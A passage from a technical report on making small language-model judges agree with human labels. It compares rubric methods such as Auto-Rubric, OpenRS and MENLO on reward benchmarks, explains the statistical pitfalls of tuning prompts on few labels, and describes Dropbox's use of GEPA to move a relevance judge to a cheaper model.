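| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard prompt | 82.25 | 85.63 | 78.93 | 85.88 | 78.57 |
| Qwen3-8B, ICAI | 84.45 | 93.13 | 79.73 | 88.24 | 76.71 |
| Qwen3-8B, Auto-Rubric | 84.60 | 93.50 | 80.91 | 88.28 | 75.71 |
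| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | 81.98 | 93.70 | 78.20 | 82.60 | 73.40 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 90.93 | 97.80 | 86.50 | 96.00 | 83.40 |

Auto-Rubric raises Qwen3-8B's average by 2.8 points. Every prompted judge in the comparison had the same number of votes per item on each benchmark: ten on RewardBench 2, five on RewardBench and JudgeBench, and one on RM-Bench. Voting doesn't explain the gain, because the rubric's advantage on RewardBench 2 stayed at 6 to 7 points with anywhere from one to thirty votes.

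Auto-Rubric's advantage over other prompts is less clear. ICAI, an earlier method that also condenses preferences into written principles, comes within 0.15 points of Auto-Rubric's average, a gap about as large as Auto-Rubric's variation between runs. ICAI is a point ahead on Qwen3-14B and 2.7 points behind on Qwen3-32B. The hand-written MT-Bench and Arena-Hard prompts use no labels from the optimisation, yet both beat Auto-Rubric on JudgeBench with Qwen3-8B. Auto-Rubric's own gain there is nine more correct pairs out of 350. However, the Arena-Hard prompt isn't a safe choice, since it lowered Qwen3-32B's score on the same benchmark from 75.71 to 71.43.

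A rubric can also lower the score of a judge from the same family as the model that wrote it. The HelpSteer3 rubric lowered Qwen3-14B's score on RM-Bench from 87.70 to 83.15, but it helped the 8B and 32B versions. A second rubric, built from the UltraFeedback dataset, raised Qwen3-14B's score to 88.72.

### The comparison with trained reward models

The last two rows of the table are reward models, which learn from many preference pairs to give better responses higher scores. Xie and colleagues stress that Qwen3-8B with a rubric beats Skywork-Reward-V2 built on the same model. This is striking because the rubric was derived from 70 pairs, while the Skywork model trained on 26 million. But the Skywork model built on Llama-3.1-8B scores 90.93, more than six points above Qwen3-8B with the rubric, so the claim that a rubric can replace training depends on which reward model it is compared with.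 The first version of the paper left the Llama-based model out of the results table, and the revised version includes it.

The comparison also mixes two ways of scoring RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues average the six domains, so the 102 questions with several good answers count as much as the 495 on staying on topic. Xie and colleagues seem to count every prompt equally, since only that weighting reproduces their overall score for Qwen3-32B from its domain scores. Skywork's Qwen3-8B version scores 78.20 averaged over domains, but would score about 84.4 weighted by prompt, above Auto-Rubric's 80.91. That would raise its average over the four benchmarks to about 83.5 and cut Auto-Rubric's lead from 2.6 points to one.

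Xie and colleagues also relied on more labels than the 70 they count. They compared rubrics written by Qwen3-32B, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, and picked Qwen3-32B because its rubrics worked best across judges on RewardBench 2. They then reported results on the same benchmarks. Choosing among only three models is unlikely to inflate the scores much, but a team that copies the procedure would need separate labels for making that choice.

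### How much of the gap to a large judge disappears

The large judge is Claude Sonnet 4, a proprietary model from 2025. The revised results include its scores with and without the rubric, so we can compute the share of the gap both when only Qwen3-8B gets the rubric ($G_1$) and when both judges get it ($G_2$).

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4 | $G_1$ | $G_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.93 → 93.50 | 94.61 → 95.81 | 34% | −38% |
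| RewardBench 2 | 74.37 → 80.91 | 86.70 → 86.90 | 53% | 51% |
| RM-Bench | 86.90 → 88.28 | 85.70 → 89.49 | – | – |
| JudgeBench | 73.14 → 75.71 | 78.29 → 83.18 | 50% | −45% |
| Average of the four | 81.84 → 84.60 | 86.33 → 88.85 | 61% | 5% |

A team that replaces an untuned Claude Sonnet 4 with Qwen3-8B would lose 4.5 points on average if Qwen is also untuned, and 1.7 if it is tuned. If the team would otherwise have given Claude the same rubric, switching to the tuned Qwen loses 4.3 points, because the rubric helped the large judge nearly as much as the small one.

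RewardBench 2 is the exception. Claude gained almost nothing there, so its lead over Qwen3-8B shrank by about half on either measure. On JudgeBench, where the judge has to recognise a correct answer, Claude gained almost twice as much as Qwen3-8B, and its lead grew from 5.2 to 7.5 points. Explicit criteria evidently let the stronger model use more of its problem-solving ability.

The 5% figure is fragile. On RM-Bench, the small judge started ahead of Claude, so there was no gap to close and including that benchmark distorts the average. Without it, $G_1$ is 51% and $G_2$ is 18%. With the rubric from UltraFeedback, they are 57% and 19% across all four benchmarks. Qwen3-235B is a cleaner comparison because it starts ahead of Qwen3-8B on every benchmark. Against that model, $G_1$ is 53% and $G_2$ is 10% or 14%, depending on which of its two published scores is right. In all these versions, the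 tuned small judge closes at least half of the gap to an untuned large one, but less than a fifth when both have the rubric.

### Which errors the rubric repairs

The domain scores for Qwen3-32B show where a rubric helps:

| RewardBench 2 domain | No rubric | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Several good answers | 56.86 | 82.35 |
| Safety | 77.13 | 87.47 |
| Factual accuracy | 65.68 | 74.53 |
| Precise instructions | 46.88 | 52.50 |
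| Mathematics | 85.79 | 86.34 |
| Staying on topic | 92.93 | 93.13 |

Judging safety and questions with several good answers depends partly on policy, such as when a model should refuse a request and how to treat equally correct answers, and a prompt can state that policy. Judging mathematics depends on solving the problem, and the rubric barely changed the results there. The gain on factual accuracy is more surprising, because the rubric contains no facts. It tells the judge to check names, numbers and dates, which probably led Qwen3-32B to use knowledge it had but didn't apply. In one programming task, the judge overlooked a function's wrong return type without a rubric, but caught it with the rubric's heading on strict compliance.

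The rubric also made the judge less susceptible to style. On the hardest chat items in RM-Bench, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 37% to 51%. Xie and colleagues then used the rubric-guided judge to pick training examples for another model, Qwen2.5-7B. Correcting for length and formatting raised the resulting model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 54.2% to 57.0%, but lowered the win rate of a model trained on Skywork's verdicts from 55.1% to 50.3%.

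These are qualities of a good judge in general, and the method may not have learned much about any particular group of annotators. The preferences in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4's scores and those in HelpSteer3 from people, yet the two rubrics give Qwen3-8B almost the same average, 84.42 and 84.60. If the rubrics had captured what distinguishes human annotators from GPT-4, the difference would probably be larger on a test of human taste. But the labels in RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench come largely from checks of whether an answer is correct or follows the instructions, and only partly from human judgement.

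These scores therefore don't show that 70 pairs are enough to recover a team's unusual scoring policy. Steps 4 and 5 could even make that harder, since a model that merges dozens of criteria into five headings may drop a rule that applies to a few items. The team can quickly check whether the local rules it knows about are still there by reading the final rubric.

### Llama-3.1-8B

An appendix repeats the test with an older model of the same size:

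| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 76.21 | 43.80 | 55.99 | 61.71 | 59.43 |
| HelpSteer3 rubric | 79.80 | 45.36 | 58.57 | 63.57 | 61.83 |
| UltraFeedback rubric | 79.13 | 46.23 | 59.60 | 64.10 | 62.27 |

The rubric helped Llama-3.1-8B on every benchmark. The average gain of 2.4 to 2.8 points is close to Qwen3-8B's, but Llama had far more room to improve. The HelpSteer3 rubric removed only 6% of Llama's errors, compared with 15% of Qwen3-8B's and 18% of Claude's. On RewardBench 2, Llama gained 1.6 points, while Qwen3-8B gained 6.5. Measured against Claude Sonnet 4, $G_1$ is 9% and $G_2$ is zero.

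Xie and colleagues conclude that their method is "a performance multiplier rather than a substitute for base model capability". The results support this. Switching to a newer model of the same size added 22 points without any rubric, about eight times what the best rubric added to the old model.

### A rubric for every comparison

A fixed rubric has to suit recipes, proofs and medical questions alike. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, have the judge write new criteria for each pair instead. Their system, OpenRS, gives the judge a list of general principles. The judge first notes what would be unacceptable in this case, such as dangerous advice or a broken instruction. It then lists up to five decisive differences between the two responses, turns them into criteria with weights $w_k$, and gives each criterion a verdict $v_k$ from −2 to 2. A program combines the verdicts:

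$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

If the first response is slightly better on a criterion with weight 3 and much worse on one with weight 1, $s$ is $(3 \times 1 - 1 \times 2)/4 = 0.25$, and the first response wins. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and OpenRS records "Same" if the results conflict.

OpenRS writes the criteria for a pair without labels, but improving its general principles takes about 2,000 human-labelled pairs. A Qwen3-30B model proposes edits to the principles, and Qwen3-235B tests each edited version on those pairs. Jia and colleagues also train the editing model on its most successful edits. When the 235B judge used the original, expert-written principles instead, its score fell from 90.7 to 85.4 on RewardBench 2 and from 82.3 to 74.6 on preferences of Chinese-speaking users. Writing the criteria from the question alone, before seeing the responses,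 lowered the scores nearly as much, to 86.2 and 75.5.

One step that Jia and colleagues took is closer to what a team with few labels could do. They compared the judge's verdicts with a small set of Chinese preferences, looked for recurring mistakes and adjusted the principles, with experts approving the changes. This raised agreement from 80.9% to 82.3%, a gain of only slightly more than one standard error on about 1,200 test pairs.

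Small judges can run OpenRS, but they trail the large one most where the labels are human preferences or the instructions are exact:

| | RewardBench 2 | Chinese preferences | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, Qwen3-8B | 75.1 | 73.5 | 92.4 | 89.5 |
| Score, Qwen3-235B | 90.7 | 82.3 | 93.0 | 91.6 |
| "Same" verdicts, Qwen3-8B | 26.9 | 28.3 | 15.1 | 7.4 |
| "Same" verdicts, Qwen3-235B | 10.6 | 20.1 | 7.4 | 6.3 |

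On JudgeBench, Qwen3-8B scores within about two points of Qwen3-235B, a model almost thirty times its size. Jia and colleagues take this as evidence that the method works at any scale. However, the scores overstate the accuracy of an indecisive judge. On the Chinese preferences, Qwen3-8B's correct and "Same" verdicts add up to more than 100%, so the "Same" verdicts can't all have counted as errors. If the reported score excludes them, Qwen3-8B gave the right verdict in both orders on about 53% of all pairs and Qwen3-235B on about 66%, a gap of 13 points instead of 9. The gap is much larger in the precise instructions domain of RewardBench 2, where Qwen3-8B scored 26.9% and Qwen3-235B 73.5%.

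Neither $G_1$ nor $G_2$ can be computed for OpenRS without scores for the same judges under a plain prompt. Scores from other papers can't replace them, because they depend too much on the set-up. For example, Qwen3-8B with no rubric scores only 60.9% on JudgeBench when it must give the same verdict in both orders of the two responses.

### Rubrics that mislead a small judge

That stricter evaluation comes from Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, who tested whether small judges can write their own rubrics. They first trained two 8B models as judges on 5,000 preference pairs, then gave them a checklist for each comparison. The checklist came either from the small model itself or from Qwen3-32B. The averages cover the same four benchmarks as before:

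| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Rubric by Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.7 | 75.6 | 78.4 |
| Tulu3-8B | 55.0 | 52.8 | 70.4 |

Qwen3-8B gained little from its own rubrics and Tulu3-8B got worse with its own, but both improved with rubrics from the larger model. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Qwen3-8B did worse with criteria it had written itself. Better criteria alone probably don't explain the full 15-point rise for Tulu3-8B. If the larger model sees both responses when it writes the checklist, it can build its own preference into the criteria, so the small judge may partly repeat the larger model's verdict. Auto-Rubric's fixed rubric can't pass on a verdict in this way, because Qwen3-32B finishes it before the judge sees any test item.

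Kawabata and Sugawara also had GPT-5 grade self-written rubrics and picked 300 hard items from RM-Bench that had at least one good and one bad rubric. On these items, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 61% without a rubric, 75% with a good one and 49% with a bad one. GPT-5 had access to the correct verdicts when it graded the rubrics, so a team without labels couldn't select the good ones as reliably. A plausible rubric can make a small judge less accurate than it would be with none, so it is worth checking rubrics against labelled pairs.

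### How much small judges gain from human-written rubrics

The question of who writes the rubric disappears if people do it. Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025), in *MENLO*, tested how naturally chatbots respond in 47 language varieties. Annotators graded responses from 1 to 5, and judges then graded them either with a detailed human-written rubric or with only the names of the five grades. The table gives macro-F1 for judges that saw one response at a time:

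| Judge | No rubric | Rubric | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16.00 | 23.06 | 7.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.50 | 22.27 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.59 | 28.53 | 2.94 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22.71 | 27.93 | 5.22 |
| o3 | 25.43 | 26.54 | 1.11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.26 | 32.23 | 9.97 |

The rubric raised macro-F1 by an average of 4.3 points across eight judges. It helped Qwen3-4B, the smallest, a lot and Llama-3.1-8B hardly at all, so size alone doesn't determine whether a judge can use a rubric. The large judges benefited just as unevenly, so the share of the gap closed depends heavily on which of them is used for comparison. Against GPT-4.1, Qwen3-4B has a $G_1$ of 113%, which means that with the rubric it overtakes the untuned large judge. Its $G_2$ is −46%, because GPT-4.1 gained even more from the rubric. Against o3, $G_1$ is 75% and $G_2$ is 63%.

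Showing the judge both responses to a prompt and asking for a grade for each helped far more than the rubric. Without a rubric, this raised Qwen3-4B's score from 16.00 to 32.74 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 21.50 to 30.89. Adding the rubric then raised Qwen3-4B's score by another 2.7 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 1.4. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that a second response gives the judge a point of reference, as a rubric does, so a judge that has one benefits less from the other. A team that collects preference pairs already has two responses to each prompt and can try grading them together before deriving a rubric.

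## How far a few labels can be trusted

The rubric that Xie and colleagues derived raised Qwen3-8B's average score by about three points, which they could measure because their benchmarks contain thousands of items. A team with 40 labels could not detect a gain that small. It could easily find a larger gain that isn't real, because an optimiser that compares many prompts on few labels tends to pick one that scored well by chance.

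### Sampling error

Suppose a judge agrees with people on 24 of 30 held-out items. If the items are a random sample, the standard error of this 80% is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{30}} \approx 0.073$$

or about 7 points. Another 30 items could easily have given 73% or 87%. Halving the error takes four times as many labels, so even 120 labels leave an error of almost 4 points. Kappa is less precise still, because its formula divides by $1 - p_e$. With a chance agreement of 50%, an error of 7 points in accuracy becomes roughly 0.15 in kappa.

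For a judge that gets 24 out of 30 items right, the textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 80%, from 66% to 94%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against this interval for samples of fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations, it contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time instead of 95%, even with 100 items. If a judge gets all 30 items right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which is clearly wrong. Bowyer et al. recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, which each take a line or two of code. The Wilson interval is 63% to 90% for 24 out of 30, and 89% to 100% for 30 out of 30.

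All these intervals assume that the items are independent. Forty summaries of ten articles contain less information about a judge's accuracy than forty summaries of forty articles, because a judge that misreads one article may get all four summaries of it wrong.

### The luck of the best prompt

Suppose an optimiser compares 20 prompts on 40 labels, and all 20 have a true accuracy of 75%. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 6.8 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning prompt looks about 13 points better than it is (12 by an exact binomial calculation). Its measured accuracy is therefore 87% or 88%, but the judge will be right on 75% of new items.

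Real prompts are not independent. Most are rewordings of one another and fail on the same hard items, and a failure that all of them share doesn't help any of them win. What matters is the share $d$ of items that one prompt gets right and another gets wrong. For $K$ equally good prompts, the model in Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, leads to an expected overstatement of about

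$$\kappa_K \sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

where $\kappa_K$ (unrelated to Cohen's kappa) is the average maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, 1.16 for five prompts and 1.87 for 20. Independent prompts with 75% accuracy differ on 37.5% of items, which gives the 13 points above. If they differ on only 20%, luck alone produces the following apparent gains, in points:

| Labels | Best of 5 prompts | Best of 20 prompts |
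|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 13 |
| 40 | 6 | 9 |
| 100 | 4 | 6 |

If some prompts really are better than others, part of the top-scoring prompt's lead is real. In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 selection items, between 1% and 51% of that prompt's lead over the average candidate remained on new items.

Their tasks were sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics. None is a judging task, but each has a known right answer to match, as a judge with human labels does. They ran GEPA and MIPROv2 on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and scored the resulting prompts on 600 held-out items as well as on the items used for selection:

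| Optimiser and starting prompt | Task | Selection items | Apparent gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, basic | Questions | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, basic | Bank queries | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, already optimised | Questions | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA, already optimised | Bank queries | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| GEPA, already optimised | Questions | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, already optimised | Bank queries | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
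| MIPROv2, basic | Bank queries | 16 | 5 | −1.6 |

The first row shows that the selection score can be misleading even when the real improvement is large. The risk of being misled is greatest when the starting prompt is already good, because little real gain is available and most of the gain the optimiser reports is luck. GEPA's published gains were measured on separate test sets, so these results don't call them into question.

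In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) describe a check that needs no extra labels. They take the item-by-item score differences between the winning prompt and the starting prompt and subtract the mean, so that no real gain remains. They then flip the signs of these differences at random to simulate as many prompts as the optimiser tried, and keep the best. Repeating this 20,000 times gives a distribution of gains due to luck.

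On mathematics problems with DeepSeek V4 Flash, SkillOpt and GEPA each gained 6.0 points on their selection items, but on held-out items SkillOpt gained only 0.4 points and GEPA gained 4.4. SkillOpt, which edits a separate document of advice for the model, had tested 20 candidates on 50 items, where luck alone gave a median gain of 6.2 points. GEPA had tested three candidates on 100 items, where luck alone gave more than 4.9 points only 5% of the time. Even a large gain on selection items does not guarantee a gain on held-out items. With Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt raised the selection score on a question-answering task from 0.620 to 0.776, but the held-out score fell by 3.2 points.

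### Testing one change

When only two prompts remain, it is best to compare them item by item. Suppose a new prompt corrects six of the old prompt's errors on 40 held-out items and introduces two new ones. Accuracy rises by 10 points. The other 32 items tell us nothing about which prompt is better, because both were right or both were wrong. If the prompts were equally good, each of the eight remaining items would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 6 to 2, in either direction, is

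$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{8}{6} + \binom{8}{7} + \binom{8}{8}}{2^8} = \frac{74}{256} \approx 0.29$$

If a new prompt corrects six errors on 40 labelled items but makes two new ones, the exact version of McNemar's test gives $p = 0.29$. A difference at least this large would therefore appear in 29% of such comparisons between equally good prompts. Six corrections and no new errors would give $p = 0.03$. With two new errors, the prompt would need ten corrections, a gain of 20 points, to get below 0.05. In the same proportions, 100 items would yield 15 corrections and 5 new errors, which give $p = 0.04$. But if those were the true rates, a test on 100 items would still miss the improvement about half the time.

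A $p$ of 0.29 is no reason to reject the new prompt. If both prompts cost the same to run, the new one is still probably the better choice, but the team can't claim a 10-point gain.

For scores on a scale, the same idea works with random sign flips. The test takes the change in agreement for each item, randomly flips the signs many times, and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed total. Either test is valid only on items that were not used to choose the new prompt.

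### Splitting the labels and stopping the search

A tuned prompt needs held-out labels even though the model's weights never change. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that selecting a prompt and measuring it on the same data causes bias. The following splits are reasonable starting points. The last column gives the approximate 95% margin of error for a judge with 80% accuracy.

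| Labels | For tuning | Held out | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | All, with cross-validation | None | ±12 points or more |
| 100 | 40 | 60 | ±10 points |
| 300 | 100 | 200 | ±6 points |

The best way to split labelled examples between learning and selection depends on the optimiser. In Hu and Tang's longer GEPA runs on the question task, the held-out gain was 18.5 points with 16 selection items, 20.4 with 64 and 19.0 with 256. Extra selection items made little difference, though GEPA also had 256 other labelled examples to learn from. MIPROv2, by contrast, gained 5.8 points with 16 selection items and 11.4 with 256.

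Cross-validation is a better use of 40 labels than holding out ten, which would give an accuracy estimate with a standard error of 13 points. Five-fold cross-validation divides the labels into five groups of eight, runs the whole optimisation on four groups, tests the resulting prompt on the fifth, and repeats until every group has served as the test. Every label then contributes to the estimate, and no prompt is tested on a label it was tuned on. The prompt to use comes from a separate run on all 40 labels. The estimate therefore describes what the procedure achieves with 32 labels, not the accuracy of the final prompt, and it takes five extra optimisation runs. Choosing a prompt on all 40 labels and then testing it on each group isn't cross-validation, because the prompt has already been fitted to every group. With any split, outputs based on the same document or conversation should stay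 in the same group.

If a team can still get labels, it is simpler to freeze the prompt and then label a fresh random sample. At 80% accuracy, about 60 labels give a margin of error of 10 points, and about 250 give 5 points. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last prompts on 64 new items removed the average bias in the reported gain, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

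The search can usually be short. When Qwen3.5-4B improved its own one-sentence prompt in Hu and Tang's runs, the first round of rewrites produced at least 90% of the final gain. Only 7% of later rewrites on one task and 20% on the other were improvements. Fixing the number of rounds in advance is sensible, as is stopping if the best prompt's lead over the starting prompt is no bigger than chance would explain.

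It is worth testing several candidate prompts per round. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) found that choosing the best of five new prompts on labelled data beat accepting each rewrite untested, whereas checking a single rewrite did not clearly help. But requiring a significant result at every step is too strict. With Hu and Tang's older Qwen2.5 models, this rule reduced the held-out gain on the question task by 7 to 12 points because it blocked many good changes along with the bad ones. It makes more sense to save the significance test for the final comparison.

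It also helps to read the winning prompt, since an optimiser may simply copy text from the examples into it, as Dropbox's did.

### A judge that did worse on new items

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes*, had a larger set of labels than most teams. They studied whether language models describe data less faithfully when the facts in it are false. A judge rated each generated text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the data. They labelled 540 texts and repeatedly revised the judge's prompt to bring the scores of DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview closer to the labels. Then they froze the prompt, labelled another 108 texts and tried the same prompt on other models. The table gives the quadratic-weighted kappa and the percentage of exact matches:

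| Judge | Kappa, tuning | Kappa, held-out | Exact, tuning | Exact, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 54.8 | 48.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 65.7 | 71.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 | 65.4 | 71.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 | 66.7 | 69.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning | 0.776 | 0.755 | 67.6 | 70.4 |

Kochelka and colleagues interpret DeepSeek's fall as overfitting. Results from the other four judges support this. Those judges matched people slightly more often on the new texts, so the texts were probably no harder. DeepSeek's kappa also fell by about ten times the 0.02 variation the researchers saw when they ran the same judge twice. But the sample is only 108 texts, and the 6.7-point drop in exact matches is only 1.3 standard errors, so it could be chance.

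The choice of judge affected the size of the study's main result. DeepSeek scored texts based on false facts 0.18 points lower than texts based on true ones, while Kimi scored them only 0.05 points lower. This difference would have been hard to predict from DeepSeek's scores on the tuning texts, because 81% of those scores were within one point of the human score.

### Ten held-out questions

The drug-discovery study by Granqvist and colleagues used a number of labels closer to what most teams can collect. Copying labelled examples from a pool of 20 into the prompt of Gemini 3.1 Pro raised its mean agreement from 0.80 to 0.86 on ten other questions. The net improvement was five half-steps over 40 verdicts (four per question).

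Even if exactly five verdicts got better and none got worse, the coin-toss calculation gives $p = 0.06$, and the evidence is weaker if others got worse. Four verdicts on the same answer are also not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than 40. The selection effect is probably minor here, because the method copies labelled examples into the prompt without searching through many candidates. However, Granqvist and colleagues had picked Gemini as the best of four judges on all 30 questions, including these ten, so both agreement scores may be slightly too high.

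The gain is plausible, but ten questions are too few to establish it. The same is true of the InstaJudge results on the JudgeBench subjects with only six training pairs.

### When the labels are unreliable

The calculations so far assume that the labels are correct. In the drug-discovery study, five experts each graded five of the questions twice and gave the same grade 82% of the time. Suppose an annotator grading pass or fail randomly departs from their own standard on a share $\varepsilon$ of items. Two gradings then agree with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$, which is 82% when $\varepsilon$ is 10%. A perfect judge would agree with such labels only 90% of the time. The measured gain would also be only $1 - 2\varepsilon$ times the real gain, so a 10-point improvement would show up as 8 points and take more labels to detect.

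Differences between annotators are a bigger problem than slips. The five experts agreed fairly well on completeness (Fleiss's kappa, a version for several raters, was 0.63), but kappa was only between 0.12 and 0.27 on the other three criteria. On one of these, whether the assistant stayed within its intended scope, one expert failed 1 of the 30 outputs and another failed 13. A majority vote removes random slips but can't reconcile two readings of the same rule. If one expert supplies all the labels, even a held-out set won't show that the prompt has been fitted to that expert's reading. Having a second person label about 20 of the items is an easy way to check.

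Annotators also change their criteria as they work, which *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls "criteria drift". In its study, nine practitioners graded the output of a prompt that extracts names from tweets. Some added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted existing criteria. Two began by failing any output with an entry that wasn't a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an acceptable output to be consistent with earlier grades.

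If the grading criteria drift, the optimiser receives contradictory examples and may produce a rule to reconcile them. The remedy is to grade a first batch, write down the rules that emerge, and regrade everything. Kochelka and colleagues did this by having their four annotators discuss unclear cases, extend the guidelines and review all the scores at the end. They also hid the judge's scores during annotation so that these could not influence the labels.

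Agreement among several LLM judges can't replace human labels. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made judges agree more with one another but no more with people.

### Correcting the average instead of the judge

Sometimes a team needs only an average, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that people would accept. It can then leave the judge as it is and use the labels to measure and subtract the judge's bias. This method is called prediction-powered inference. With $N$ unlabelled outputs, $n$ labelled ones, human scores $s$ and judge scores $\tilde{s}$, the estimate is

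$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 2,000 unlabelled answers. Of 50 labelled answers, it passes 42 and people pass 36, so it is too lenient by 12 points, and subtracting these gives a corrected pass rate of 68%. If it passed seven answers that people failed and failed one that people passed, the standard error is about 5.5 points. The 50 labels alone would give 72%, with a standard error of 6.3 points. Adding the judge's 2,000 verdicts therefore reduces the error about as much as adding 17 labels would.

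*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how many human labels such methods can save. For pass/fail scores and random samples, adding the judge's verdicts to the human labels can make an unbiased estimate at most as precise as one from $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many human labels alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. In the example, $\rho^2$ is about 0.33, so 50 human labels plus any number of judge verdicts can give no more precision than about 75 human labels alone.

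They also proved that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge agrees with people on at least half of the items but no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case, a judge can save at most half the labels. For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge makes 10 mistakes. The judge is most useful if it rejects all 10 wrong answers along with 10 right ones. A rejected answer is then as likely to be right as wrong, and $\rho^2$ is 0.44, so each label is as useful as 1.8 labels without the judge. This number approaches 2 as the model's accuracy approaches 100%.

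The limit is higher for better judges. If the judge makes only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the evaluated model's mistakes, the limit is $2/\varepsilon$. In practice the savings are smaller. When GPT-4 judged chatbots on MT-Bench, the factor stayed below two for every model, and Dorner and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the gain rarely exceeded 50%. A small judge that grades a stronger model is usually held to the limit of two, unless something such as a reference answer makes judging much easier than answering.

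*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach and includes the judge's true and false positive rates in the estimate. Neither correction makes individual verdicts more accurate, so neither helps a team that uses its judge to filter individual answers. The bias can also differ from one evaluated model to the next, so each model needs its own labels. Those labels need to come from outside the tuning set, because an optimised judge makes fewer mistakes on that set than elsewhere and the correction would be too small.

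## Moving a judge to a smaller model or to changed data

Tuning fits a prompt to one model and one batch of labels, but cheaper models come out, vendors retire old ones, and users start asking about other things. A team then has to decide whether to keep its prompt or tune it again. Dropbox faced this decision when it moved a judge from a large proprietary model to cheaper ones. Kleinkop and colleagues studied the case where the data changes but the model stays the same.

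### Dropbox's relevance judge

Dash is Dropbox's search tool for a company's documents and messages. *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* (Wang and Meyerzon, 2026) describes the judge that scores, from 1 to 5, how relevant a document is to a query. Dropbox uses the scores to rank results, produce training data and compare versions of its search. Human annotators score a sample of query–document pairs on the same scale and briefly explain each score.

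The best version of the judge ran on OpenAI's o3. It agreed closely with the annotators but cost too much to run on all the pairs Dropbox needed to score. Dropbox tried the same prompt on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that is much cheaper to run, though far too large to count as small in this report, and quality dropped. Adapting a prompt by hand took one to two weeks per model, so Dropbox used GEPA instead.

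Dropbox measures disagreement by the normalised mean squared error (NMSE), which is the average squared gap between the judge's score and the human one, scaled to run from 0 to 100. The largest possible gap is 4 points, so the natural formula is

$$\text{NMSE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\big(J(x_i;p)-y_i\big)^2}{16}$$

The penalty is then 6.25 for a miss by one point, 25 for two points and 100 for four points. Replies that the parser can't read count as fully wrong.

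For each pair on which judge and annotator disagreed, a short program wrote a message for GEPA. An invented example:

```
The judge gave 4 and the annotator gave 2: 2 points too high.
Annotator's reason: this is last year's travel policy.
Judge's reason: the title contains both words of the query.
```

The annotator's reason shows that the judge overlooked the date, which a new instruction can address.

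In early runs, the new prompts contained keywords, usernames and whole phrases from the labelled documents, which lowered the error on those documents but not on others. Some prompts also changed the scale to 1–3 or 1–4. Squared error may have encouraged this, because a judge that never gives a 5 can't be four points too high. Dropbox reminded the optimiser model in every message not to copy examples or keywords or change the scale, and to look for a general rule. The model may ignore this reminder, so a program could also reject any prompt that shares a long phrase with a labelled document or names a different scale.

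The tuned prompt cut gpt-oss-120b's NMSE from 8.83 to 4.86. If the formula above is right, the typical error (the root mean square) fell from 1.2 points to 0.9. Adapting the judge to a new model now took one or two days, and Dropbox could label 10 to 100 times as many pairs for the same money.

Wang and Meyerzon conclude that the method preserved quality at a much lower cost. However, they give no error figure for o3, so neither $G_1$ nor $G_2$, the two versions of the share of the gap closed, is known for this move. They also don't report how many labels the optimiser used or whether the error comes from held-out pairs, which would be useful to know given the trouble with copied text.

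### Format repair on a 12-billion-parameter model

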